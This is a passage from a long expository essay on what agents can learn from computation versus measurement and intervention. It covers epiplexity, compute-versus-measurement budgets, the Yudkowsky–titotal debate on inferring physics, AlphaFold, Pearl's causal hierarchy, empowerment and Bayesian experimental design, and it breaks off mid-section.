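A pseudorandom generator, for example, might stretch a random seed of 128 bits into a million bits. The ordinary entropy of the output is at most 128 bits, because the seed determines the output. But Finzi and colleagues prove that, for an observer with a realistic time limit, a secure generator's output has nearly the maximum time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity. The proof assumes that secure generators exist, which most cryptographers believe.

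They also trained language models to predict how a row of 64 cells, each on or off, would look after 48 steps of a simple rule. Under one rule, the models soon predicted the result almost perfectly. Under another they made no progress, and under a third they kept improving as they used more compute. The starting row always determined the final row, so in principle the models had all the information they needed. An agent therefore can't tell from the simplicity of a process whether more thinking will help it predict the outcome.

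AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess without any human games. It started with only the rules and a learning method, and ended up playing better than any human. This is consistent with the data processing inequality because the rules of chess determine which moves are best, so AlphaZero's task was a very large version of the π safe. An agent that wants to know how a new drug affects the liver has no complete set of rules to practise with.

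Synthetic data, which one AI model generates to train another, has the same limit. It can't add facts about the world that were missing from the first model and its inputs, though it can present known facts in a form the second model can learn from more easily. Finzi and colleagues also warn that epiplexity doesn't depend on any particular task, so data with a lot of structure may still be useless for a given decision.

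### Dividing a budget between measurement and compute

A simple model shows how an agent might divide its spending. Suppose a water company wants to predict the average level of a planned reservoir. It measures rainfall at the site n times and feeds the average into a computer simulation. Each run of the simulation draws its own random weather, so the company takes the average of m runs. If the two kinds of error are unrelated, their variances add:

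error variance = σ²/n + τ²/m

Here σ is the standard deviation of one rainfall measurement, scaled to its effect on the predicted level, and τ is the standard deviation of one run.

Suppose σ and τ are both 10 and the company has 100 measurements. With 100 runs, the error variance is 1 + 1 = 2. With 10,000 runs, it is 1 + 0.01 = 1.01. More runs cannot reduce it below 1, because every run uses the same uncertain estimate of rainfall. Doubling the runs from 10,000 to 20,000 would reduce the variance by only 0.005, while doubling the measurements would reduce it by 0.5.

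To find the cheapest way to reach a target variance, let a be the cost of a measurement and b the cost of a run. One more measurement reduces the variance by about σ²/n², so a dollar spent on measurement reduces it by σ²/(an²). A dollar spent on runs reduces it by τ²/(bm²). At the cheapest mix these must be equal, since otherwise the company could save money by moving some of its spending from one to the other. Setting them equal gives n/m = (σ/τ)√(b/a), and multiplying both sides by a/b gives

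measurement spending / compute spending = (σ/τ)√(a/b)

The table shows the cheapest way to reach a variance of 2 at three sets of prices, again with σ = τ = 10. The formula allows fractions of a measurement.

| Cost per measurement | Cost per run | Measurements | Runs | Measurement spending | Compute spending | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $1 | 55 | 550 | $5,500 | $550 | $6,050 |
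| $100 | $0.01 | 50.5 | 5,050 | $5,050 | $50.50 | $5,100.50 |
| $1 | $1 | 100 | 100 | $100 | $100 | $200 |

When compute becomes 100 times cheaper, the ratio of measurement spending to compute spending rises from 10 to 100. But the total cost drops by only 16%, because measurement already made up most of it. If measurement became 100 times cheaper instead, the total cost would drop by 97%.

With a fixed accuracy target, cheaper compute slightly reduces the company's measurement spending, from $5,500 to $5,050, despite the higher ratio. If the company instead had a fixed budget of $6,050 and wanted the best possible prediction, it would raise its measurement spending to about $5,990. In this model, cheap compute therefore makes an agent want more access to the world only if the agent has a use for greater accuracy.

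All of this assumes that the simulation provides no information about rainfall. If the company instead only wants to know the average rainfall, and has a climate model whose runs are each as accurate as a measurement, with unrelated errors and no bias, it should buy whichever is cheaper. At $1 a run, 50 runs would give a variance of 2 for $50, and cheap compute would replace measurement entirely, reversing the earlier result.

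Few simulations are that good. If the climate model were always wrong by 1 unit in the same direction, its mean squared error after m runs would be 1 + 100/m. A hundred runs would bring this down to 2, but no number of runs could bring it below 1. Running the model again wouldn't reveal the bias either. The company would have to compare the model's output with real rainfall.

### How much can a falling apple reveal?

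Some writers think that a strong enough reasoner would need very little data. In *That Alien Message*, Yudkowsky (2008) tells a story about a world of very intelligent people who see stars flicker in a pattern that gives them one bit per second. After about seven weeks they have a grid of 4,194,304 bits, and more grids follow at ten-year intervals. They eventually work out that the grids show moving objects in a universe with five dimensions of space, and infer much of its physics.

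Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, argues that even Einstein used only a tiny fraction of the information in his observations. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple by webcam would think of general relativity by the third frame and take it seriously, though it might still favour Newtonian mechanics. His ideal is *Solomonoff induction*, which considers every hypothesis a computer could represent, gives simpler ones a higher prior probability, and updates those probabilities by Bayes' theorem.

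He accepts that finite data impose a limit, since one more bit can't be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining probability. But 20 fully informative bits could single out one hypothesis from a million equally likely ones, and a webcam frame contains far more than 20 bits. It is harder to determine whether those bits depend on which hypothesis is true.

In 2023 a computational physicist who writes as titotal called the apple passage wrong, or at least misleading. titotal takes it to mean that three frames would make Newtonian gravity highly probable, and that one frame of an apple and one of a blade of grass would make general relativity fairly probable. Yudkowsky made a weaker claim, that general relativity would be under consideration. titotal acknowledges this weaker reading but argues that what matters is whether the agent could use what it had learned.

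Bayes' theorem shows what the frames could add. For two hypotheses h₁ and h₂ and evidence e,

P(h₁ | e) / P(h₂ | e) = [P(e | h₁) / P(e | h₂)] × [P(h₁) / P(h₂)]

For an apple falling near the Earth, Newton's theory and Einstein's differ by roughly one part in a billion. A webcam can't detect this difference, so on the apple's motion alone, both theories give the frames practically the same probability. The first ratio on the right is therefore about 1, so watching the apple doesn't change the agent's preference between the theories. Unlimited compute could help the agent think of both theories, but it couldn't help the agent choose between them.

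The conclusion then depends mostly on the prior probabilities, and the two writers expect different ones. Yudkowsky thinks the physics of our universe is "not that complicated in an absolute sense", and an agent fluent in the right geometry might find Einstein's equations short. titotal replies that the agent also has to explain what it sees. To explain the apple's fall by the attraction of masses, it must assume an unseen object about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in view. "Things accelerate downwards" is a much simpler explanation.

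Noise makes the problem harder. Two apples of 0.1 kg, half a metre apart, attract each other with a force of about 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons. titotal estimates that a gentle breeze pushes on an apple with a force of 0.02 newtons, billions of times stronger. (titotal's figure for the resulting acceleration is more than ten times too small, but correcting it doesn't affect the argument.) If the breeze varied at random by that amount, it would take about 6 × 10¹⁹ independent observations to reduce the error to the size of the attraction. Even that many might not be enough, because the apples might change the airflow in a way that consistently pushes them together, and more video would not remove that bias.

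Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between masses in the 1790s with heavy lead balls, a delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts. Because this setup reduced the noise in his measurements, he didn't need a more powerful analysis to detect the attraction.

titotal also lists rival explanations for the apple's fall. The camera might be on an accelerating spaceship, or the ground might pull on everything with a constant force. The first is especially hard to rule out. The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, an article about a paper by the DeepMind researcher Tom Zahavy, describes how Einstein imagined a physicist in an accelerating lift and concluded that the physicist couldn't tell acceleration from gravity. titotal's own pictures of an apple and some grass turn out to be computer graphics, made with software that used neither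 theory of gravity.

In Yudkowsky's story, too, the people need new data to choose between theories. After the first grid, years of work don't settle which of their two leading theories is right. The second grid favours one of them within its first 128 bits, and the third forces a major change to the physics they have inferred. At the end, they get access to the aliens' internet, read about the aliens' experiments, and send instructions to laboratories. Although they are far better thinkers than the aliens, they still use the aliens' observation channels and actuators.

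The history of general relativity gives each writer some support. Zahavy argues that Einstein faced no crisis in the data. Newton's theory had passed very precise tests, and astronomers had tried to explain the one known anomaly, a small shift in Mercury's orbit, with an unseen planet, Vulcan. Einstein still found a better theory, which suggests that a strong reasoner can go well beyond what the data seem to demand. But he already knew a great deal of physics, and others had to test his theory. Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026), a commentary by a theoretical physicist, recounts that general relativity explained Mercury's extra shift of about 43 arcseconds per century without any adjustment. It also predicted that the Sun would bend starlight by twice the Newtonian amount, which astronomers checked during an eclipse in 1919.

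Physicists have several frameworks for quantum gravity, including string theory and loop quantum gravity, and Science 2.0 points out that no experiment favours one over the others. More computation can produce more frameworks. IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026) reports that the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran used about 400 million tokens of GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, to develop a new approach, and that reactions to it were mixed. Even if his mathematics is correct, someone will still have to find an observation that distinguishes his theory from its rivals.

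Testing how well AI systems reason from little data is hard, because they have usually read about the discoveries used to test them. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes a test in which a language model with 20 billion parameters had to pick the successful reinterpretation from two candidates, such as relativity and Lorentz's aether theory. The test used three historical episodes and two invented ones. When the names were visible, the model was right in 87% of 60 trials. When the researchers replaced the names but kept the statistics on how well each candidate fitted the data, it was right in 48%, no better than chance. It still got relativity right every time, because the formula was recognisable. A stronger model might do better, but this small model's high score with the names visible probably came from what it had already read.

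People can also give a system the answer by choosing its problem carefully. In the discussion *Minds that make optimal use of small amounts of sensory data*, one objection to a law-finding program was that its makers had told it to look for conserved quantities in a setting where they knew this would work. A commenter who appears to be Yudkowsky agrees that the program doesn't support his claim about superintelligence.

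A fairer test would remove general relativity from a model's training data, supply only earlier observations, and see whether the model could develop a similar theory. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed this test with a cutoff of 1911, and *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) discusses it. Success would support Yudkowsky's view that good reasoners can form the right hypothesis from modest evidence, but it would not show that three frames are enough, since physicists in 1911 had centuries of measurements.

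### When the agent already knows the laws

An agent with internet access can look up general relativity. In a second reply in 2023, the same physicist used computational chemistry to argue that knowing the laws of physics would still leave many practical questions unanswered.

In principle, the Schrödinger equation determines the properties of a crystal. But even the smallest unit of table salt, one sodium atom and one chlorine atom, has 28 electrons. Recording their joint state on a grid with only ten points in each direction would take 10⁸⁴ numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Chemists therefore use approximations. The work grows with the cube of the number of electrons in a fast method called LDA, and with the fourth power in a more accurate method called GW. If 100 electrons take a minute with LDA and 100 minutes with GW, 1,000 electrons will take about 17 hours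 with LDA and nearly two years with GW.

LDA often gives less than half the true value of the *band gap*, the range of energies that electrons in a material can't have. As with the bias in the climate model, more processors would speed up the calculation but not correct the error. Other approximations give different answers, so chemists need measurements to find out which to trust for which materials. Even an exact method would need facts about the particular sample, such as its temperature and impurities, that can't be derived from the laws of physics.

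This is a stronger objection than the apple, because the agent runs into trouble even with excellent prior knowledge. But it depends partly on chemists' current methods. An exact solution takes an enormous amount of computation, but there could still be an accurate approximation that takes little, and a more capable agent might find it.

Current AI systems still make mistakes that experiments have to correct. Inc. Russia reported in December 2026 that Google DeepMind and the Polish start-up Molecule.one had used AI to develop a new way of making organic compounds. The system planned 384 experiments in 30 minutes, and a robotic laboratory carried them out. Most of the reactions failed to give the desired result at first. Chemists found that some starting materials were incompatible and helped correct the conditions, and the project eventually produced 52 compounds. Running the experiments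 was a quick way to find the problem, though a better planner might have predicted it by calculation.

### AlphaFold

AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, is probably the best-known case of computation replacing measurement. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds up, and its shape strongly affects what it does. Physics governs the folding, so it seems that enough computation could predict the shape, but simulating the process atom by atom is too slow for most proteins. For decades, biologists therefore measured shapes in the laboratory instead of calculating them, for example by scattering X-rays off protein crystals, and shared the results in a public archive called the Protein Data Bank.

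DeepMind trained AlphaFold on these experimental structures to predict a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence and the sequences of related proteins. Researchers can now often use a prediction where they once needed a new experiment. The work earned Hassabis a share of a Nobel prize in 2024, as The Economist's *AI companies want to become frontier scientific researchers* reports.

None of this conflicts with the data processing inequality, because the archive, the related sequences and the designers' knowledge of proteins are all part of the data. AlphaFold works because proteins obey the same physics and many share ancestors, so measuring some of them provides information about others. But the factory draws each card safe's code independently, so an agent could read the cards in 100,000 safes and still know nothing about the next code.

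In the spending model, AlphaFold is a simulation that can stand in for measurement. Each new prediction takes little compute because biologists had already done decades of experiments, and the archive of their results helps with every later protein. Counting only the compute for a new prediction therefore understates what it took to replace measurement with simulation.

The replacement is also incomplete. Predictions are less reliable for proteins unlike those in the archive, and researchers can't tell from a protein's shape whether a drug that binds to it will be safe. The Economist reports that Isomorphic Labs, a DeepMind spin-out, has updated AlphaFold 3 to do for biochemical reactions what its predecessor did for folding. The company has 17 candidate molecules under development. Before any of them can become a medicine, someone will have to test it in patients, and faster processors can't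 eliminate the time that takes.

An agent that wanted to repeat AlphaFold's success in another field would first need a comparable archive of measurements. If one existed, permission to use it might help the agent more than a laboratory or a larger computer. If none existed, someone would have to make the measurements.

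## Why agents need actuators as well as sensors

Even a very large archive of measurements may leave open some questions that an agent can answer only by changing something and seeing what happens.

Suppose a biologist measures two genes, A and B, in millions of cells. Each gene is active in half of the cells, and the two genes are in the same state in 90% of cells. Gene A might control gene B with a 10% error rate, gene B might control gene A in the same way, or a third gene that she isn't measuring might control both.

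All three explanations can produce exactly the same data: both genes active in 45% of cells, neither in 45%, only A in 5% and only B in 5%. Measuring a million more cells wouldn't help the biologist choose between them, because each new result would be equally probable under all three, just as each new frame of the falling apple was practically equally probable under Newton's theory and Einstein's.

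She can choose between the explanations if she can set the genes herself. An *intervention* sets a variable from outside instead of only observing it. Suppose she tosses a coin for each cell to decide whether to force gene A on or off. Gene A's usual causes then no longer affect it, so the two genes will agree more than half the time only if A affects B. She can then repeat the experiment with B. The table shows how often the genes would agree.

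| Explanation | She only watches | She randomises A | She randomises B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A controls B | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| B controls A | 90% | 50% | 90% |
| A third gene controls both | 90% | 50% | 50% |

### Seeing, doing and imagining

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted questions about cause and effect into three layers, roughly seeing, doing and imagining. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) illustrates how much seeing and doing can differ with an invented drug. Records show that 74% of the patients who took it survived, against 32% of those who didn't. But 25% would survive if health officials gave the drug to everyone, compared with 40% if they gave it to nobody.

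The records are misleading because of how doctors choose whom to treat. A quarter of the patients have natural resistance to the disease. The drug helps them, but everyone else who takes it dies. Doctors usually prescribe it to patients with high blood pressure, and in this population only resistant people have high blood pressure. As a result, about 74% of the patients who took the drug were resistant, compared with 5% of those who didn't.

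An agent that knew how the doctors made their choices could find the right answer without an experiment, by comparing patients with the same blood pressure. Among those with high blood pressure, the drug raises survival from 70% to 100%. Among the rest, it lowers survival from 31% to 2%. Weighting these figures by the size of each group gives the correct overall survival rates of 25% with the drug and 40% without it.

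This method relies on causal knowledge that isn't in the records. The records would also fit a world where the drug does nothing and a hidden factor drives blood pressure, prescriptions and survival. In that world, 44% of patients would survive whatever the officials did.

Bareinboim and colleagues prove that this kind of gap is normal. They describe a system by a set of rules, each of which determines one variable from other variables and background factors. An intervention replaces a rule with a fixed value. According to their *causal hierarchy theorem*, for almost any such system, knowing everything in one layer doesn't settle every question in the layer above. A system drawn at random has zero probability of being an exception. There are no exceptions between seeing and doing, because for every system there is another that produces exactly the same observations but responds differently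 to some intervention. Bareinboim and colleagues add that no amount of computing time or data from the lower layer can close the gap.

The gap exists even when nothing seems to be related to anything else. In another of their examples, there are in effect four equally common types of patient:

| Takes the treatment? | Recovers? | If the patient had done the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Would still recover |
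| No | Yes | Would still recover |
| Yes | No | Would still not recover |
| No | No | Would recover |

Giving the treatment to everyone would raise the recovery rate to 75%, compared with 50% if nobody took it. Yet the treatment looks useless, because half of the patients recover in both the treated and untreated groups.

The theorem still allows passive data to settle particular causal questions. Bareinboim and colleagues note that, under fairly mild assumptions, researchers can often work out parts of a causal structure from observation alone. For example, suppose genes A and C are unrelated but both are related to gene B. If there are no hidden causes, A and C must both affect B, because any other arrangement would make A and C related.

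The agent also doesn't have to intervene itself. It could read about somebody else's trial, or find a hospital that ran short of the drug and allocated it by lottery. In these cases, the agent learns by observation from what other people did with their actuators. The theorem therefore supports a need for interventions, but it supports a need for the agent's own actuators only when nobody has already done the right experiment.

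Experiments have limits too. Suppose a treatment saves half of all patients and kills the other half, who would have survived without it. A randomised trial would find 50% survival with and without the treatment, the same result as for a treatment that affected nobody. If a patient took the treatment and died, the trial couldn't show whether they would have lived without it. That question belongs to the layer of imagining, and nobody can both treat and not treat the same patient. An agent would need another way to distinguish the two kinds of patient.

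### How many experiments are enough?

A biologist with 1,024 genes instead of two would have 523,776 pairs to sort out. *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* (Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines, 2012) calculates how many experiments this kind of problem takes if the agent randomises some variables in each experiment and measures all of them. The calculation assumes that there are no hidden common causes or feedback loops, that sample selection doesn't distort the results, and that the data show exactly which variables are independent.

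If the agent can randomise only one variable per experiment, N − 1 experiments are enough for N variables, and no strategy can guarantee success with fewer. If it can randomise any number of variables at once, it needs log₂ N + 1 experiments in the worst case when N is a power of two. For 1,024 genes, that is 1,023 experiments with the first method and 11 with the second.

One way to do it in 11 is to number the genes from 0 to 1,023 in binary, which takes ten digits. In the first experiment, the biologist separately randomises every gene whose first digit is 1. In the second, she does the same for every gene whose second digit is 1, and so on through the tenth. Any two genes differ in at least one digit, so for every pair, at least one experiment randomises one gene and leaves the other alone, which shows whether the randomised gene directly affects the other.

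Randomising a gene doesn't show whether other genes affect it, because a coin toss has replaced its usual causes. In the eleventh experiment, the biologist therefore randomises nothing and just observes which pairs of genes are directly connected. If two genes are connected and she already knows that the first doesn't affect the second, then the second must affect the first.

At one experiment a day, randomising genes one at a time would take nearly three years, and randomising them together would take 11 days. Eberhardt and colleagues show that 191 experiments would be enough for an agent that could set up to 16 genes at once. More actuators can therefore save time that a faster processor couldn't.

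These figures count experiments, each of which might need a very large sample of cells to show reliably that two genes are independent. The analysis also takes compute. Checking a single pair against every possible set of the other genes would take 2¹⁰²² checks, although good algorithms avoid most of them. Real genes also have feedback loops and hidden causes, which the proofs don't cover. For hidden causes, Eberhardt and colleagues offer only a conjecture of N experiments on single variables, or 2 log₂ N on several at once, which would be 1,024 or 20 here. But these are worst cases, and an agent may finish much sooner if it has prior knowledge or an algorithm that chooses each experiment based on the result of the last.

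### What a robust agent must have learned

An agent can learn good habits without causal knowledge, but those habits can fail when circumstances change. A doctor, for example, could learn which patients usually do well on which drug without knowing why. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent that can cope with enough changes to its environment must have learned a causal model of it.

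Richens and Everitt's agent observes some variables, makes one decision, and gets a utility that depends on the decision and the environment. They assume that the decision doesn't affect the environment, as with a diagnosis or a forecast, and that the best decision depends on how the environment behaves. They consider interventions that fix a variable, shift it or add noise to it, and tell the agent which change was made. An optimal agent makes the best decision after every such change, and after every random mixture of them. They prove that, for almost all environments, someone who saw only these decisions could reconstruct every causal relationship behind the agent's utility, along with the probabilities.

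The mining company, which digs if the probability of ore is above 1/3, can illustrate a simple version of Richens and Everitt's method. Suppose an outsider knows this threshold but not the probability p that the company assigns to ore. The outsider tells the company that somebody has secretly removed the ore from a random fraction q of all sites, and raises q until the company stops digging. If it stops at q = 1/6, then (1 − 1/6) × p = 1/3, so p = 0.4. They similarly use many mixtures of changes to find out how the variables affect each other.

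If the agent's decisions are always close to the best ones, the outsider can still reconstruct an approximate model, though it may lack some weak causal links. When the decisions fall only slightly short of the best, the model's error grows in proportion to the shortfall. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to make good decisions after any of these changes.

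Together with the causal hierarchy theorem, this suggests that an agent with only passive data often can't become robust, however much it computes. Richens and Everitt point out that an agent can't learn a causal model if its training data don't determine one. But the proof doesn't specify how the agent gets its causal knowledge. It might have read about other people's experiments, or its designers might have built the knowledge in.

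The theorem also sets a very high standard, since the agent has to cope with interventions on every variable that affects its utility, and most agents need far less. How far ahead an agent plans matters too. *General agents contain world models* (2025) offers a similar theorem, but also proves that an optimal myopic agent doesn't need to learn how likely its actions are to lead to each new state. An agent with a single narrow task can therefore do well with little causal knowledge, just as it may have little use for observations.

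### Empowerment

Actuators help an agent learn, but sensors also make actuators more useful, because an agent can't steer well if it can't see the effects of its actions. In 2005, Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced a measure that depends on both. *Empowerment* is the largest amount of information that an agent's actions can send to its own later observations. Engineers call the most information that a channel can carry its *channel capacity*. Here, the channel runs from the actuators, through the world, to the sensors:

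empowerment = max I(A; S)

where A is the agent's action or sequence of actions, S is what its sensors report afterwards, and the maximum is over all the probabilities with which the agent could choose its actions.

Suppose a robot has four buttons, each of which lights a lamp of a different colour, and a camera that can tell the colours apart. If the robot presses each button a quarter of the time, the camera's reading carries log₂ 4 = 2 bits about which button it pressed, so the robot's empowerment is 2 bits. If the camera can tell only two warm colours from two cold ones, empowerment drops to 1 bit. Adding a hundred more buttons wouldn't raise it, because a reading with two possible values can't carry more than 1 bit. A better camera couldn't raise the empowerment of a four-button robot above 2 bits.

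A sensor that the agent's actions can't affect, such as a telescope pointed at a distant star, gives the agent no empowerment by itself, but it can help by showing what the agent's other actions will do. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, tested this with a robot dog that lay on a desk, tilted its head at random and measured the distance to whatever was in front of it. They sometimes put a book there. The robot's empowerment ranged from 0.52 to 2.03 bits without knowledge of the book and from 0.61 to 2.15 bits with it, depending on how finely they divided the tilts and distances. They then used a computer search to find the two-state memory that gave the robot the most empowerment. When knowing about the book made a significant difference, the best memories usually provided most of the same gain, using only the robot's own actions and readings.

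Klyubin and colleagues also asked what sensors would evolve if evolution favoured empowerment. They simulated an agent on a grid with a signal source that grew weaker with distance. The agent could stay still or move one cell in any of four directions. Its sensor had up to 20 detectors placed around the agent and reported which one received the strongest signal. In each generation, the simulation kept the sensors that gave the agent the most empowerment over four moves, with a small penalty for each detector.

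The same principle favoured different sensors depending on how far from the source the agent started. Up to 11 cells away, the best sensors were clusters of detectors that showed roughly where the agent was relative to the source. At 12 cells or more, they were arcs that showed only the source's direction.

In an earlier experiment, Klyubin and colleagues fixed the sensors and let the actuators evolve. A wide variety of designs emerged that worked equally well. They suggest that actuators are under less selection pressure than sensors because an agent can choose its actions freely to make up for a poor actuator design, but can't choose what information the world provides. They expect that real limits on energy and movement would increase the pressure on actuators.

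They also predict that, because processing information takes energy, evolution would tend to remove senses and actions that don't match, such as actions whose effects the animal can't tell apart or senses that its actions can't affect. The simulations didn't test this hypothesis. It can't hold for every sense, since many animals detect the length of the day, which they can't change, and use it to time their breeding. The simulations also don't show that evolution favours empowerment, because the researchers chose empowerment as the measure of success.

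### The pull between control and learning

Empowerment measures how much an agent influences what it observes. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent's *plasticity* as the amount of information that flows the other way, from its observations to its later actions. This is the sum, over all steps, of how much the observations so far reveal about the next action beyond what the earlier actions already reveal. An agent that follows a fixed script has no plasticity, however good its sensors are.

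Abel and colleagues treat the agent and its environment as two systems that exchange signals. Each receives what the other sends, so each one's plasticity equals the other's empowerment. If Alice and Bob play poker and each is the other's whole environment, Alice's influence on Bob's play is Bob's plasticity.

They then prove that the two quantities compete. All the information that the agent's actions and observations share must flow in one direction or the other, and the total can't exceed what the signals can carry. If there are two possible actions and two possible observations at each step, for example, then over ten steps

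empowerment + plasticity ≤ 10 bits

An agent that used all 10 bits for control would have no plasticity during those steps.

Abel and colleagues illustrate this with a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a light and a lever. In the leftmost room, the lever does nothing and a coin toss determines whether the light is on. The lever works more reliably in each room to the right, until it controls the light completely in the last one. The mouse can learn the most about the coin in the leftmost room and nothing about it in the rightmost, where it has the most control.

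The biologist faces a similar problem. If she randomised genes A and B together, she would control both completely but learn nothing about whether one affects the other. To find out, she has to randomise one and observe the other without interfering with it.

However, agents can still acquire both sensors and actuators under this result. The limit rises if the agent gains both more possible actions and more possible observations, so a mouse with two lights could control one and watch the other. The limit also applies only to learning and control during the same stretch of time, so an agent can learn first and take control later.

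Plasticity is also an imperfect measure of learning. Under this definition, every agent in a deterministic environment has zero plasticity, because the environment could not have behaved differently. An agent that learned the way out of a fixed maze would therefore score zero. Abel and colleagues suggest that a version based on the agent's memory or beliefs could avoid this problem.

### Measuring empowerment in language model agents

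Empowerment is hard to calculate directly for an agent that reads and writes text, because the same situation can be described in so many ways. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) presents a way to estimate it from records of what agents do. The method measures *effective empowerment*, the average information that an agent's action carries about a randomly chosen later state, given the current state. Unlike standard empowerment, which depends on what an agent could do, effective empowerment depends on what it actually does, so an agent that has many options but gets stuck in a loop has a low score.

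Their method trains one neural network to predict later observations, both from the current observation alone and from the observation and action together. The difference between the two predictions' scores is used to estimate how much the action affects what the agent observes later. They tested the method in a small grid of squares and in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with discs on three rods, where they could also calculate the right answer directly. The agents used two models from 2024, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The estimates ranked states in much the same order as the direct calculation, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.94, where 1 would be a perfect match.

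In the grid, effective empowerment was very low when immovable boxes enclosed the agent, higher when there was an open route between them, and highest when the agent could push the boxes. When the researchers made the tasks harder by adding boxes or discs, effective empowerment fell further below its theoretical maximum, and the agents' average rewards fell too. Song and colleagues also report a strong correlation between effective empowerment and performance on more realistic tasks using websites and software tools.

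This correlation suggests that effective empowerment is a useful sign of ability. It doesn't suggest that these agents tried to increase it, since the researchers had told them to reach particular goals. The measure also depends on the variety of those goals. An agent that always took the same action in the same state would score zero, however capable it was, because its action would carry no information beyond the state itself.

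### Empowerment and what the agent wants

An obvious objection is that empowerment ignores the agent's goals. Klyubin and colleagues discuss this using another of their simulations, in which a cart has a pole hinged to its top. At each step, a controller pushed the cart left or right, whichever led to the greatest empowerment over the next ten pushes. This kept the pole balanced, although nobody had given the controller that task. Once the pole leans too far, it will fall whatever the controller does, so the controller's empowerment is zero. A controller that maximised empowerment would therefore never let the pole fall to the right, even if somebody wanted it to.

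Klyubin and colleagues reply that an upright pole is still a good place to start. A controller can let an upright pole fall to the right, but it can't raise a fallen one. If an agent doesn't yet know what it will want, a state with high empowerment gives it a good chance of achieving whatever goal comes up. Arguments that treat power as a set of options rely on the same reasoning.

The reply is much weaker for an agent that already knows its goal. Suppose such an agent can enter one of two rooms. One has ten switches that control ten lamps, which gives it 10 bits of empowerment. The other has a single button that opens a safe, which gives it 1 bit. If the agent only wants the safe open, it should choose the room with the button, and also controlling the lamps would not help it.

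Klyubin and colleagues also argue that a long enough time horizon can bring empowerment into line with an agent's goals. A predator loses options while chasing prey because it uses time and energy, but it gains more by eating and living longer. This works for goals that help the agent survive, but not for an agent that would give up its own future to achieve something else, such as a rescue robot that has to destroy itself to free someone.

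## How to choose the most informative experiment

An agent with sensors and actuators still has to decide which experiment to run. In 1956 the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed choosing the one with the largest expected drop in entropy, which is the experiment's information gain. His rule is the most common form of *Bayesian experimental design*, which picks the experiment that scores best under the agent's current beliefs. Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, give the formula, which in simplified notation is:

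expected information gain = H(θ) − Σ P(y | d) H(θ | y, d)

Here θ is what the agent wants to know, d is the design of the experiment, and the sum covers every possible outcome y. The result is the mutual information between θ and the outcome. Mutual information is the same in both directions, so the agent can also calculate it from the outcome's entropy:

expected information gain = H(y | d) − Σ P(θ) H(y | θ, d)

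In other words, an experiment is informative if the agent can't predict the outcome now but could predict it if it knew θ.

### The twelve coins

A well-known puzzle shows how the rule works. An agent has twelve coins that look the same, but one is fake and weighs slightly more or less than the others. The agent has to find the fake and work out whether it is heavy or light, using only a balance that compares two groups of coins. There are 24 equally likely hypotheses, so the agent starts with log₂ 24 = 4.58 bits of uncertainty.

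The balance is always accurate, so the outcome would be certain if the agent knew the answer. The information gain therefore equals the entropy of the outcome. This can't exceed log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits, because there are only three possible outcomes. The table shows how many hypotheses would fit each outcome of the first weighing.

| Coins on each side | Left side heavier | Right side heavier | Balanced | Information gain |
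|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 20 | 0.82 bits |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 1.25 bits |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 12 | 1.50 bits |
| 4 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 1.58 bits |
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 4 | 1.48 bits |
| 6 | 12 | 12 | 0 | 1.00 bit |

Weighing six against six has only two possible outcomes, because the sides can never balance. Weighing four against four makes all three outcomes equally likely. It is also the only first weighing in the table that guarantees the agent can finish in three weighings. Two more weighings can have at most nine different results, and every other choice might leave ten or more hypotheses.

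If the agent numbers the coins and weighs 1–4 against 5–8, it can finish as follows:

- If the left side is heavier, one of coins 1–4 is heavy or one of coins 5–8 is light. The agent weighs 1, 2 and 5 against 3, 4 and 6. If the left side is heavier again, either 1 or 2 is heavy or 6 is light, and weighing 1 against 2 settles it. If the right side is heavier, weighing 3 against 4 does the same. If they balance, 7 or 8 is light, and the agent compares those two.
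- If the right side is heavier, the agent does the same with "heavy" and "light" swapped.
- If the sides balance, the fake is one of coins 9–12. The agent weighs 9, 10 and 11 against 1, 2 and 3, which it now knows are genuine. If these balance, the fake is 12, and comparing it with a genuine coin shows whether it is heavy or light. If they don't, the agent knows whether the fake is heavy or light, and weighing 9 against 10 identifies it.

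An agent that only compared the coins in pairs might need seven weighings. Planning can reduce this to three, but not to two, because two weighings have only nine possible results, which is too few to distinguish 24 hypotheses.

### The design loop

The agent can choose each experiment after seeing the result of the last, which is called *adaptive design*. Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, use this approach to help language models play 20 Questions, in which a player has to identify something by asking yes-or-no questions. Each question is a simple experiment. One turn has six steps:

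1. **Set out current beliefs.** The model lists possible answers that fit what it knows. If it has learned that the target is a man born in the 20th century, the list might include Barack Obama, Steve Irwin and Elvis Presley. The program gives each name the same probability.
2. **Propose candidate designs.** The model suggests several questions.
3. **Simulate the outcomes.** For each question and each name, the model estimates the probability of a "yes".
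4. **Score the candidates.** The program calculates each question's expected information gain.
5. **Run the experiment.** The program asks the question with the highest score.
6. **Update.** The program removes names that don't fit the answer, adds new ones that do, and starts again.

Choudhury and colleagues give illustrative scores for five questions, in bits:

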